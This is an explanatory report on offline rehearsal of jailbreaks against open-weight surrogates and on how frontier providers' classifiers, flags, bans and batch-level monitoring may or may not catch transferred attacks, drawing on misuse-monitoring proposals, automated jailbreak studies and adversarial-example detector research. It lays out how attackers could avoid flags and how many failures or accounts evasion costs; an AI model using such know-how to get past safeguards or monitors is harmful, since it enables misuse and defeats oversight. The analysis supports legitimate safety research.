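# Offline rehearsal of jailbreaks on open-weight models and the monitoring of frontier AI services

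## Monitored services, open-weight models and transferred attacks

Most people reach the strongest AI models through monitored services. The provider runs the model on computers it controls, users send prompts through a chat product or a programming interface (an API), and the provider can record both the prompts and the responses. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its parameters, also called weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run a private copy, where no provider sees the queries.

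Both kinds of model usually come with safeguards against dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Finding one often takes many failed attempts, and on a monitored service those failures can draw the provider's attention. An attacker may be able to avoid this through offline rehearsal, which means developing and testing the jailbreak on privately run models before using it on the monitored service. People disagree about how much protection monitoring still gives against an attacker who rehearses, and much of the disagreement depends on how the services work.

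### What a provider can see and do

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) distinguishes attackers by what they control. "Query access" is the ability to send a model inputs and receive its outputs, and "model control" is the ability to change its parameters. Against an attacker who has only query access, a provider can log and monitor activity, ban users who appear malicious, repair the weakness that an attack exposed, verify identities, and cap the number of queries.

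OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by level of risk, according to *Safety checks*, its page for developers who build on its models. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Developers can also attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for the individual end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the developer's other customers. The page does not include the thresholds for the risk levels or how long OpenAI keeps its logs.

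A provider cannot monitor a private copy of an open-weight model. There is no account to suspend and no outside log, and only the owner's computing resources limit the number of attempts. The owner can also control the model itself, which is a larger advantage than privacy alone. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies noted that attackers who can change the weights directly can remove any guardrails.

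### The layers around a frontier model

The fullest public description of how the safeguards fit together concerns a hypothetical company. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out the protections that they expected frontier developers to use, as part of a structured argument that the risk from misuse stays below a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the preparations for releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, lists a similar stack: refusals by the model, classifiers around it, and "offline detection and threat disruption". (The word "offline" there presumably refers to analysis after a conversation has ended. It has nothing to do with offline rehearsal.)

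The innermost layer is the model's training to refuse. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported these figures from its own tests, which cover only one domain. A refused exchange stays in the provider's logs, if the provider keeps them, but in the design of Clymer and colleagues the classifiers record incidents. If the model refuses a request and no classifier detects it, there is no flag, meaning no record that a safeguard scored the interaction as suspicious.

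The next layer consists of classifiers, separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the pair that Anthropic built around its Claude models. One reads the user's input. The other scores the answer after each word fragment the model writes and stops the output once the score passes a threshold. In automated tests, the guarded system refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers refused 14 per cent.

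A failure at this layer is much more visible to the provider. In the hypothetical design, both classifiers block immediately and log the incident, which attaches a flag to the account. The attacker usually learns that this version of the prompt does not work. But a single flag is weak evidence of bad intent. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million requests, most of them presumably for harmless requests. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* likewise tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

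This is why providers also look at an account's history. In the hypothetical design, repeated suspicious requests lead first to a temporary suspension, then to a warning, then to a ban. If the incidents are egregious enough, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder to return under a new account. For Astra, accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI's monitoring considers more context for high-risk users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, as reposted by a news site, adds that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context.

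Each failed attempt adds to an account's count, so the tenth failure can matter much more than the first. A failed attempt can also leave the attacker unable to reuse the method. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that adds any jailbreak caught by the output classifier to the training data and updates the models every 24 hours.

A jailbreak attempt that succeeds without triggering a classifier leaves only the ordinary conversation record. That record may still be useful later, especially if the provider uses batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions or accounts instead of judging each one alone.

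### How researchers describe and score attacks

A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests without being redeveloped for each one. Sharma and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the method must work reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out detailed, specific information, so that the guarded model behaves as if it had no safeguards. A jailbreak transfers if it was developed on one system and succeeds on another. The system that stands in for the target during development is called the surrogate, and it can be a single private model or a private copy of a whole set of safeguards. Universality and transfer are independent, so a jailbreak that is universal on its surrogate may fail on every other system, and one that transfers well may work for only one request.

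The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The figure means little without the scoring rule. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its classifiers and try to obtain answers to ten dangerous questions. By its estimate, participants spent more than 3,000 hours on this. Nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, the best participant obtained no more than six. Counting any answer other than a refusal could have given a higher figure for the same transcripts.

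The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose two attacks both have a success rate of 60 per cent on the same 100 harmful requests. Testers allowed the first attack one attempt per request. They allowed the second up to 40, counting the request as a success as soon as one worked. If each attempt in the second test has the same independent chance *p* of working, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^40 = 0.6, so *p* is about 2.3 per cent.

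| | 1 attempt per request | Up to 40 attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that a given attempt works | 60% | about 2.3% |
| Queries sent | 100 | about 2,650 |
| Failed queries | 40 | about 2,590 |
| Failures per harmful answer | 0.7 | about 43 |

The assumption of equal chances is crude because real requests differ in difficulty. Even without it, the 40 requests that never yield an answer account for 1,600 failures alone. The two results have similar implications for whether a model can be broken at all, but very different implications for whether the provider would notice.

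### The search phase and the use phase

Even the first column of the table omits how many attempts went into developing the attack before the test began. In the search phase, an attacker makes repeated attempts to find a working jailbreak. In the use phase, the attacker uses it in later queries to obtain harmful help. The attacker in the second column has to start a new search with every request, and so is still searching during the use phase. An attacker with a universal jailbreak has mostly finished searching before the use phase begins.

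Clymer and colleagues do not use these terms, but their model of risk contains the same separation. They write *Q* for the number of hazardous requests that a novice makes per unit of time with an unguarded model, and *E*(*r*) for the total time needed to evade safeguards for *r* requests. Getting *r* answers then takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where an unguarded model would have required only *r*/*Q*. The model assumes that safeguards delay the attacker and change nothing else:

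*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p*_pre and *p*_post are the attacker's chances of eventually causing the harm, after a given time, without and with safeguards.

Some invented numbers show how a universal jailbreak changes the result of this equation. An attacker who needs 200 answers and gets ten a day from an unguarded model would take 20 days. If each answer also requires half a day of fresh jailbreaking, the total rises to 120 days. If the attacker instead finds a universal jailbreak in 15 days and can reuse it freely, the total is 35 days, and the protection consists almost entirely of the time spent searching. Those 15 days add the same amount to the total whether the attacker searches on the service or on a private machine, but the provider has a much better chance of spotting the attacker if the search happens on the service.

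Search times vary widely. Davies reported that his team broke one model in about ten minutes with a publicly known attack, while another model, released six months later, took over seven hours. Within a single model, biological misuse requests took roughly five hours and other harmful categories about ten minutes. Specialists recorded these times on systems from around the release of GPT-5, and Davies called time a rough metric. He also said the team had jailbroken every model it had tested.

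The length of the use phase depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues consider novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm and need help throughout. They concede that their argument is difficult to justify where a few requests are enough to do significant damage. The use phase might then consist of only a few queries, and almost anything a provider could learn about the attacker in advance would have to come from the search.

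### From image classifiers to language models

The idea of developing an attack on one model and using it against another comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would still read them correctly but a machine-learning model gets them wrong. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked an image classifier hosted remotely by MetaMind, without access to its internals. They sent it inputs, used the labels it returned to train a substitute model, and developed altered images on the substitute. The remote classifier got 84.24 per cent of those images wrong.

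A few months later Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the method to other kinds of model. A classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19 per cent of the altered inputs, and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94 per cent. Transfer rates varied widely in the paper's other tests, which used a standard set of handwritten digits. More than 94 per cent of the images altered to fool one logistic regression model (a simple statistical technique) also fooled another. In a comparison across techniques, a neural network was the hardest model to fool. It misclassified between 0.82 and 38.27 per cent of the altered images, depending on which kind of model, including neural networks, the researchers had used to develop them.

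*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why an attack on one model can work on another. In its example, one network turns an input *x* into an internal representation *φ*(*x*) and outputs *w* · *φ*(*x*). A second network computes the same outputs from a different internal representation, *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*), with weights *Q*ᵀ*w* (here *Q* is a matrix, not the request rate above). Any change to the input therefore affects both networks' outputs identically. A change made directly to the internal representation does the same harm to both only under a strict geometric condition, which a randomly chosen *Q* almost never meets. A text prompt changes the input, so it is the kind of attack that can transfer. Actual models trained on similar data compute similar but not identical functions, so the proof gives a reason to expect some transfer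 but doesn't establish how much.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to chat models. Text they developed on open-weight models also jailbroke proprietary ones, including long-superseded versions of ChatGPT and Claude. NIST takes this result to mean that open-weight models are a feasible starting point for attacks on closed systems.

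In the 2016 attacks, Papernot and colleagues had to train their substitute on the target's own answers, and for Amazon and Google they sent the target 800 queries before the first altered input. The hosts could in principle have seen this search phase. The 2023 attack relied on a surrogate that anyone can download and that does not need the target's answers, so an attacker can complete the search without sending the target any queries for its host to monitor.

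## The case that repeated failures give attackers away

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak on the service itself makes failed attempts that the provider can see. Some safety researchers conclude that safeguards can be adequate even if a determined attacker could eventually beat them, because the provider needs to notice only one attempt. If the attacker then loses their account, and perhaps faces a police investigation, even a weak monitor can offer strong protection over a long series of queries.

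### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, developed this argument into a plan in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (2024). In his view, users could jailbreak the language models of the time into almost any behaviour, and ten years of research on the problem had made only slow progress. He still thought a provider could prevent catastrophic misuse with monitors no harder to fool than Claude 2 or GPT-4.

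His main example was biological weapons. He assumed that a small team of non-experts would need the equivalent of many hours of advice, which meant at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. The developer would first remove the riskiest biology from its general model's training data and offer that knowledge only through a separate service. Customers would have to show identification, such as a passport, and might also pay five times the usual price to cover the cost of monitoring. The identity check would make bans harder to evade and give investigators the customer's name.

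Several monitors would then read the traffic. Greenblatt wanted them to differ, so that a prompt that gets past one might not get past the rest. Some would see only the question, some only the answer, and some a version with parts missing or paraphrased. They would look for both jailbreak attempts and questions about weapons. Human experts would review the queries the monitors ranked most suspicious, perhaps the top 1 per cent. If the experts found evidence of bioterrorism, the provider would ban the customer permanently and refer the case to the FBI. The provider would also permanently ban customers who attempted a jailbreak, and might sue them.

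The plan fails if an attacker can jailbreak the model that answers and also get past the monitors consistently. Greenblatt hoped that nobody could learn to do both without practice, and that the bans would prevent the practice. He added that attackers shouldn't notice that they had failed to evade the monitors until they were banned. Clymer and colleagues' design doesn't meet that condition, because it blocks immediately. Greenblatt also considered blocking moderately suspicious queries, and conceded that this would allow some trial and error against the service. Silent review avoids the problem, but the attacker may already have the answer by the time a reviewer reads it.

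### What the 99.4 per cent counts

Greenblatt's worked example uses a stricter budget, in which reviewers can read only 0.1 per cent of queries. Suppose that a competent attacker needs 100 harmful queries, and that the monitors push any one of them into the reviewed 0.1 per cent with a probability of just 5 per cent. The chance that reviewers see at least one of them is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

Monitors that catch only one harmful query in 20 would therefore expose 99.4 per cent of such attackers before they finished. If review were immediate, half of them would lose their accounts by the 14th query.

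This result depends on the human reviewers. Out of a million queries they would read 1,000, and about five of those would come from an attacker who sent 100 harmful queries. Nearly all the rest would be false alarms, so a provider that banned everyone the monitors ranked this high would mostly ban innocent customers.

The calculation gives every harmful query the same 5 per cent chance of reaching a reviewer, whether the model answers it fully or refuses. The argument is therefore broader than the claim that failures give attackers away. Failures in the search phase give the provider extra chances to detect the attacker, but the 100 queries in the example could all belong to the use phase. An attacker who arrives with a finished jailbreak still has to send those queries, and how well the calculation holds depends on whether the preparation has also lowered the 5 per cent chance.

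The formula assumes that each query is an independent draw, which favors the provider. A jailbreak that gets past the monitors once may well do so again, so 100 queries built on it could carry much less risk of detection than the formula implies. Using varied monitors and randomizing the input each one receives both help, but neither guarantees independence.

The result also depends heavily on the number of queries. The chance of detection falls to 79 per cent with 30 queries and to 40 per cent with ten. Greenblatt acknowledged in a footnote that a few very good answers, from one to 30 queries, might be dangerous. He doubted that they would help much with a biological weapon, but said that this might be a crux.

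He also considered the case of 200 attackers, in which the chance that at least one completes 100 queries undetected is about 70 per cent. He proposed a rule that the provider should either shut the service down or make the monitoring substantially more reliable once more than three FBI investigations into attempted bioweapon construction are open. At a detection rate of 99.4 per cent, the fourth attacker would usually trigger this rule if the cases reached the FBI quickly.

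He accepted much looser monitoring for cybercrime. He expected models to do damage mainly by making hacking labour cheaper, so a provider that wanted to keep the damage under $100 million might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 harmful queries. He made that estimate for models not massively better than human hackers. OpenAI classifies its GPT-6 Cyber model as Critical for cybersecurity under its own risk framework in *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, so it is doubtful that the same allowance would be safe for that model.

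### A test that allows rehearsal

Greenblatt foresaw offline rehearsal and included it in the test for his plan. The provider would hire a red team, including experts in biology and language models, to attack the system. The team would know the general design of the safeguards but not necessarily the unpublished details. It could build a mock-up of the system from open-weight models, practise on it, and hope that its attacks transferred to the real one. The plan passes only if the provider is very likely to catch a team that then sends a moderate number of varied harmful queries, such as 50. Greenblatt wanted several red teams to try. An earlier, shorter version of the proposal had the 50-query test but did not mention the mock-up.

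This standard is harder to meet than the one in the worked example. Monitors that caught 5 per cent of queries would expose a team within 50 queries only 92 per cent of the time. To reach 99 per cent, they would have to catch about 9 per cent of the queries sent by people who had rehearsed. If the real monitors' design leaked after the test, the result would no longer apply, because attackers could build a better surrogate than the red team had.

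The safety case by Clymer and colleagues makes similar allowances. Its red team gets at least the resources of a real novice, including other AI models, and at least as much information about the safeguards. So neither plan depends on attackers being unable to practise elsewhere. However, both are test designs, and neither includes results from a red team that rehearsed.

The plan also has a limit that Greenblatt stated himself: it does nothing about people who misuse open-weight models directly.

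### The exchange with O'Gara

The proposal began as a reply to Aidan O'Gara, who had called for more research on models that resist adversarial inputs. O'Gara liked the plan, especially the identity checks and the human review, but he pointed out that it still relied on automated monitors, because having people read every query would cost too much. He supposed that a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 300 queries. At 15 seconds per query, a reviewer would need an hour and a quarter to read them, which costs $6.25 at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15. Software therefore has to filter out most of the traffic before human review, and O'Gara noted that attacks on detection systems often succeed 50 or even 100 per cent of the time.

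Greenblatt thought such success rates were the wrong measure, because his plan could work with monitors that missed 95 per cent of harmful queries. He also expected that the attackers in those studies had been free to try repeatedly and had not faced a varied set of monitors. O'Gara agreed that this was true of the paper he had cited, but said that others had done about as well against models like Claude that combined several defences. As far as he knew, Claude's provider did not ban users who attempted misuse, so nobody had tested that part of the plan. He thought bans would probably help a lot.

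By the end, O'Gara and Greenblatt were fairly close to agreeing about the monitors of the day. O'Gara thought that Claude 2 could probably catch 5 per cent of dangerous queries while wrongly flagging no more than one safe query in 1,000. He still worried about the future, particularly about models that accept images, where attacks might regularly get past the monitors more than 95 per cent of the time. Greenblatt answered that in biology a monitor can usually assess the text of an answer without seeing the image that prompted it.

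Greenblatt's example already uses O'Gara's evasion rate of 95 per cent. If the rate rises to 99 per cent, the chance of catching an attacker within 100 queries drops to 63 per cent. O'Gara also cautioned that nobody had publicly built or tested these defences, which limited how much could be learned from hypothetical numbers.

### The cost of searching on the service

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) provides better evidence on the search phase. It reported an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for two of the strongest deployed defences, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's defence and about 800,000 against OpenAI's.

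An attacker could easily have afforded the queries, which cost only about $330 and $210, but bans would probably have stopped the attack. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from enforcement. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute's shorter write-up of the same work, says that repeated flags on a standard account would likely lead to a ban. Even if Anthropic's classifiers had flagged only one query in 100, the search would have produced 6,600 flags. An attacker who lost an account after every ten flags would have gone through about 660 accounts.

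Davies and colleagues concluded that defences that judge each interaction alone are unlikely to stop this kind of attack, and that providers need to add batch-level monitoring. They thought better classifiers might not be enough, because the attack is a general method rather than a single weakness developers can patch. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since developed specific countermeasures.

People searching by hand have also needed many attempts. Davies and colleagues cite a seven-day public contest on a version of Anthropic's classifiers, in which participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Four participants obtained harmful answers to the eight target questions, and only one of them had a fully universal jailbreak. The chat total covers all participants, so it doesn't show how many times a single skilled attacker would fail before succeeding.

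Both sets of figures support the view that searching for jailbreaks on a well-defended service is conspicuous, but they come from searches against the real system, not a private copy.

### How far developers rely on bans

Clymer and colleagues count bans as a delay. In their main evaluation, the developer tells the red team when it would have lost an account and adds a penalty to the team's recorded time. The developer leaves the accounts open because constant bans would give the team less time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how large the penalty should be by finding ways around the identity checks. In a made-up example, a search takes 15 days and brings ten bans, each of which takes three days to get around. The bans raise the delay from 15 days to 45, and an attacker who searches in private avoids the extra 30 days.

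The same authors also simulated what happens when a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards stop working. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, which left time for a developer that reacts within one month. The delay comes from the assumption that causing the harm takes a long time even with an unguarded model, and it doesn't depend on where someone found the jailbreak.

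OpenAI's published rules rely more openly on repeated behaviour, such as its GPT-5 limits on organisations that keep sending high-risk requests. OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked end users from opening new accounts, since the blocks will not work otherwise. For its most capable cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes set thresholds, and the page mentions a seven-day period. This is much milder than the permanent ban and criminal referral in Greenblatt's plan, and a patient attacker could wait it out.

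OpenAI has also used an account's recent history to decide how closely to check it. In June 2026 OpenAI told users that a high volume of potentially risky biology or cybersecurity requests could trigger extra checks on every request from the account, whatever the topic. Older notices told users that their conversations had "multiple flags". By the end of July OpenAI had removed the description of the high-volume trigger from its help page. It may have dropped the practice or only stopped describing it publicly.

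Anthropic's statements about monitoring for failed jailbreaks are mixed. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it planned to run more powerful classifiers after conversations had ended, to identify both successful and attempted jailbreaks. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that it had "de-emphasized this measure" because it had not found the results actionable enough. Since Anthropic has a strong incentive to use failed attempts to catch attackers, this is some evidence that doing so is not easy. However, the February report concerned chemical and biological weapons, and in a later post on the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic again listed such monitoring as one of its layers.

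The February report relies more on the length of the use phase. Anthropic expected that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it prioritised jailbreaks that keep working across many questions without making the answers worse. Greenblatt assumed more queries than that. His 5 per cent monitors would catch about 84 per cent of attackers who sent three dozen. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its safeguards against someone who gets a detailed plan in a single session and carries it out without further help, which it acknowledged might happen.

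Flags can accumulate only where the classifiers are running. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic does find and ban some people on its ordinary services. Anthropic (2026) reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted misuse in seven areas, including biology, and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* described five biological cases, in which the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. These reports don't show how many attackers went unnoticed,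 and an attacker who had rehearsed well would be among the least likely to appear in them.

Providers also ban some people who have done nothing wrong. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and reversed about 1,700, or roughly 3 per cent. That rate is low, but many users banned by mistake may never appeal. A provider that banned people after fewer flags would catch more attackers early but would also ban more people by mistake.

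## The case that private rehearsal removes those failures

Offline rehearsal hides the search phase from the provider, which may see few failures or none if the finished jailbreak transfers. Researchers had much the same dispute about image classifiers before they had it about chat models, and malware developers have long paid to test their programs where antivirus companies can't see them.

### The argument, step by step

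1. A failed attempt can give an attacker away only if the provider sees it. This is true by the nature of monitoring and needs no test.
2. On open-weight models, attackers can make attempts that no provider sees. This is a fact about how developers release these models. Whether people who intend serious harm take the trouble is a factual question that still needs evidence.
3. Some jailbreaks developed on open-weight models also work on monitored services. Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen, but on models that are now long out of date. How often it happens on current services, which add classifiers and account checks, is the main claim still to be tested.
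4. An attacker who rehearses can therefore reach a working jailbreak with few visible failures. This follows only if transfer is common enough that the attacker doesn't have to try very many prepared jailbreaks on the service.
5. A low count of flags is therefore weak evidence that few attackers have succeeded.

A simple model shows how often jailbreaks would have to transfer. Suppose that each prepared jailbreak has the same independent chance *t* of working on the service, that every failure raises a flag, and that the provider bans an account at its tenth flag. The attacker then fails (1 − *t*)/*t* times on average before the first success.

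| Chance that a prepared jailbreak works | Average failures before the first success | Attackers banned before any success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9 | 35% |
| 1% | 99 | 90% |

Even a transfer rate of 10 per cent would be far better for an attacker than searching against the service itself, where the automated attack by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of queries. At 1 per cent, bans would still stop most attackers. Jailbreaks developed on the same surrogate probably tend to fail for the same reasons, which would make an attacker's chances lower than the model's estimate. But a refusal by the service doesn't always raise a flag, which would make them higher.

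Invented numbers can illustrate the conclusion about low flag counts. Suppose that ordinary users almost never raise a flag, and that an attacker who searches on the service has a 1 per cent chance of finishing without one. A clean record then cuts the odds that an account belongs to a successful attacker by a factor of about 100. Now suppose that half of successful attackers rehearse, and that 60 per cent of the attackers who rehearse raise no flags. About 30 per cent of all successful attackers would then have clean records, so a clean record would cut the odds by a factor of only about three.

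Rehearsal does not make a high count of flags less suspicious. It also does not change the use phase, so it would defeat Greenblatt's plan only if it taught the attacker to get past his monitors repeatedly.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) write in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that a malicious user can prepare an exploit on an open-weight surrogate and apply it immediately to a closed system, though they also call transfer "highly inconsistent". In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) expect API monitoring to be less likely to catch a transferred attack than one developed on the target. Neither claim is based on a measurement of how often a provider's monitoring misses such attacks.

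### Detectors that remember past queries

The monitoring side of the older debate began with a detector for image classifiers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) noticed that someone searching for an adversarial example through a hosted classifier usually sends long runs of very similar images. They proposed detecting these runs instead of judging each image alone, an early form of batch-level monitoring.

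Their detector keeps a compressed record of each account's recent images. For each new image, it finds the 50 most similar images in the record and counts a detection if their average distance from the new one is below a threshold. The researchers chose a threshold that would flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary images. They assumed that the service cancels the account at each detection, so the number of detections is also the number of accounts an attacker has to create.

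They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories. Two existing attacks always succeeded eventually, but one needed about 14,700 queries and triggered 288 detections per successful image, and the other needed about 325,000 queries and triggered 6,377. Both were detected about once every 51 queries. This is close to the highest rate the design allows, because the detector needs 50 earlier images before it can report anything and starts again after each report.

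The researchers then attacked their own defence with methods that disguised the similarity between queries. The best of these succeeded 76 per cent of the time but still set off 97 detections. If the service kept its records for 100 hours, an attacker using that method from one account would need more than a year to produce a single image undetected. Chen and colleagues also suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before a ban, so that attackers wouldn't know which query had triggered it.

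All of this concerns searches that the service can see. Chen and colleagues write that their approach "by definition can not detect zero-query attacks", which an attacker develops entirely offline and then replays on the target. They called such attacks surprisingly effective and proposed a second defence against them, which trains the classifier on altered images made with several other models. This reduced the success rate of one transferred attack from 73.8 to 14.4 per cent, and of another from 59.1 to 16.4 per cent. It also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent.

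They also tried an intermediate attack, in which the attacker trains a private surrogate on the target's answers, as Papernot and colleagues had done. It succeeded for only 14 per cent of images and set off 82 detections for each success.

The debate over detectors of this kind has since been mostly about how well they catch visible searches. *Blacklight* (2020) presents a rival detector and objects that the earlier one catches only a small proportion of an attack's queries, which leaves it open to a persistent attacker with many accounts. One detection in 51 queries is a small proportion, but whether it is enough depends on how much a new account costs. *AdvQDet* (2024) also compares each new query with a stored history. It acknowledges that attackers can use surrogates, but covers only attacks that query the target repeatedly. Five years after the first detector, this line of work still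 did not cover the gap that the detector's designers had conceded.

### What a flag costs the attacker

Researchers had usually measured the cost of an attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this is the wrong measure for a system that looks for bad content, because a flagged query can cost the attacker an account and an ordinary query costs almost nothing. They proposed

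cost = *N*_total × *c*_0 + *N*_flagged × *c*_flagged

where *N*_total is the number of queries, *N*_flagged is the number that the system flags, *c*_0 is the small cost of sending any query, and *c*_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flag. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook, for instance, restricted an account for a day after seven violations but let users put 1,000 photos in an album.

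Existing attacks did badly by this measure. On a standard image classifier, between 50 and 84 per cent of their queries were of the kind that a security system would flag. The researchers then showed that an attacker who plans around flags can reduce them. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, they cut the flagged queries needed for a typical image from 172 to 79. Under Facebook's rule of seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25, but using a dozen accounts for one image is still conspicuous.

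Debenedetti and colleagues described transferred attacks as "perfectly stealthy", because developing them sends no flagged queries to the target, but noted that their success rates are limited. They added that an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers will trigger flags again, because the training examples must include content that the target flags.

"Perfectly stealthy" is accurate for the search but not for the whole attack, because the attacker still has to submit the finished image, and the system will flag it if the transfer fails. Under the same simple model as before, an attacker who relies on transfer receives (1 − *t*)/*t* flags on average for each success, where *t* is the share of prepared images that get through. This is fewer than 79 if *t* is above 1.25 per cent, or one image in 80, so on these figures transfer draws fewer flags above that rate. Theotherwise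 low threshold helps to explain why low or erratic transfer rates don't reassure people who take rehearsal seriously. It would be higher for a language model if the provider learns from each failure and blocks similar prompts.

### Training against public surrogates

A third group, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), accepted in *PubDef* that monitoring can deal with repeated queries and designed a defence for the attacks that remain. They predicted that attacks developed on publicly available models would become the most common kind against security-sensitive systems. The attacker they assumed has full access to every public model trained for the same task as the target and can send the target one or more finished images, but can't query it many times. They thought this assumption suited systems that catch an attacker as soon as an attack fails.

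The defender can download the same public models. *PubDef* therefore trains the target on attacks developed against a few of them. In a small preliminary test with four public models, a defender who trained a separate classifier against the attack from each model and then chose optimally among the classifiers would have been right 73 per cent of the time. A single classifier trained against all four attacks was right more than 90 per cent of the time against each attack.

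The main tests covered 24 public models, 11 attack methods and three collections of images. The researchers assumed that the attacker would pick the most damaging combination of model and method. Under that assumption, an undefended classifier got every image wrong on ImageNet, the largest collection. The best earlier defence kept 36 per cent accuracy, and *PubDef* kept about 62 per cent. On ordinary images, *PubDef* was about 78 per cent accurate and the undefended classifier 80 per cent, so *PubDef* reduced that accuracy much less than the defence that Chen and colleagues had used. *PubDef* also worked against attacks that used public models the researchers had left out of its training.

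Sitawarin and colleagues give the most direct answer in the older literature to the argument for rehearsal. If attackers have to practise on public models, defenders can find out in advance what attackers will learn from them. But a well-chosen attack could still make their classifier mislabel more than a third of ImageNet images, including about 21 per cent that it mislabelled without any attack. They also assumed that attackers can't train or fine-tune their own models, which is harder to assume for open-weight language models because anyone with a copy can change the weights.

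Another difference is that an attack on an image classifier succeeds when it produces one wrong label, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a detailed and correct answer, often many times. The image results therefore support the reasoning in the dispute better than they support any particular number for chat models.

### Private testing of malware

Criminals have long rehearsed against security products. Counter-antivirus services let malware developers check, before releasing a file, whether antivirus programs would detect it. Ruslans Bondars ran one of the largest, Scan4You, from at least 2009 until 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Legitimate scanning services share information about uploaded files with antivirus companies and tell users so, but Scan4You let customers upload files anonymously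 and promised not to share anything.

The scanner had at least thousands of users. One tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million payment card numbers from a retailer's shops, which cost the retailer about $292 million. Another used the scanner while developing Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers, and connected it directly to the Citadel toolkit. These cases show that serious criminals valued private testing, but they don't show how much of the damage depended on it. In May 2018, a US jury convicted Bondars on two counts of conspiracy and one of computer intrusion. The U.S. Department of Justice said after the verdict that he faced up to 35 years in prison, and he later received a 14-year sentence.

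Scan4You's promise of secrecy was only partly true. *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, by the antivirus company Trend Micro, explains that Scan4You had switched off the reports that would have told Trend Micro about scanned files. But customers could also check whether security companies already distrusted a web address, and checks against Trend Micro's product ran through its own servers, so for years the company could see them. Malware developers usually ran such a check just before starting a campaign, so Trend Micro could often block a malicious domain before anyone used it. It also passed some of its findings to the FBI.

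When Scan4You disappeared in 2017, Trend Micro expected Scan4You's customers to move to the one large competitor still online. But it saw no significant growth in that competitor's address checks and concluded that most of the customers had stopped using public services of this kind. Some may have given up testing, and others may have moved to methods that Trend Micro couldn't see.

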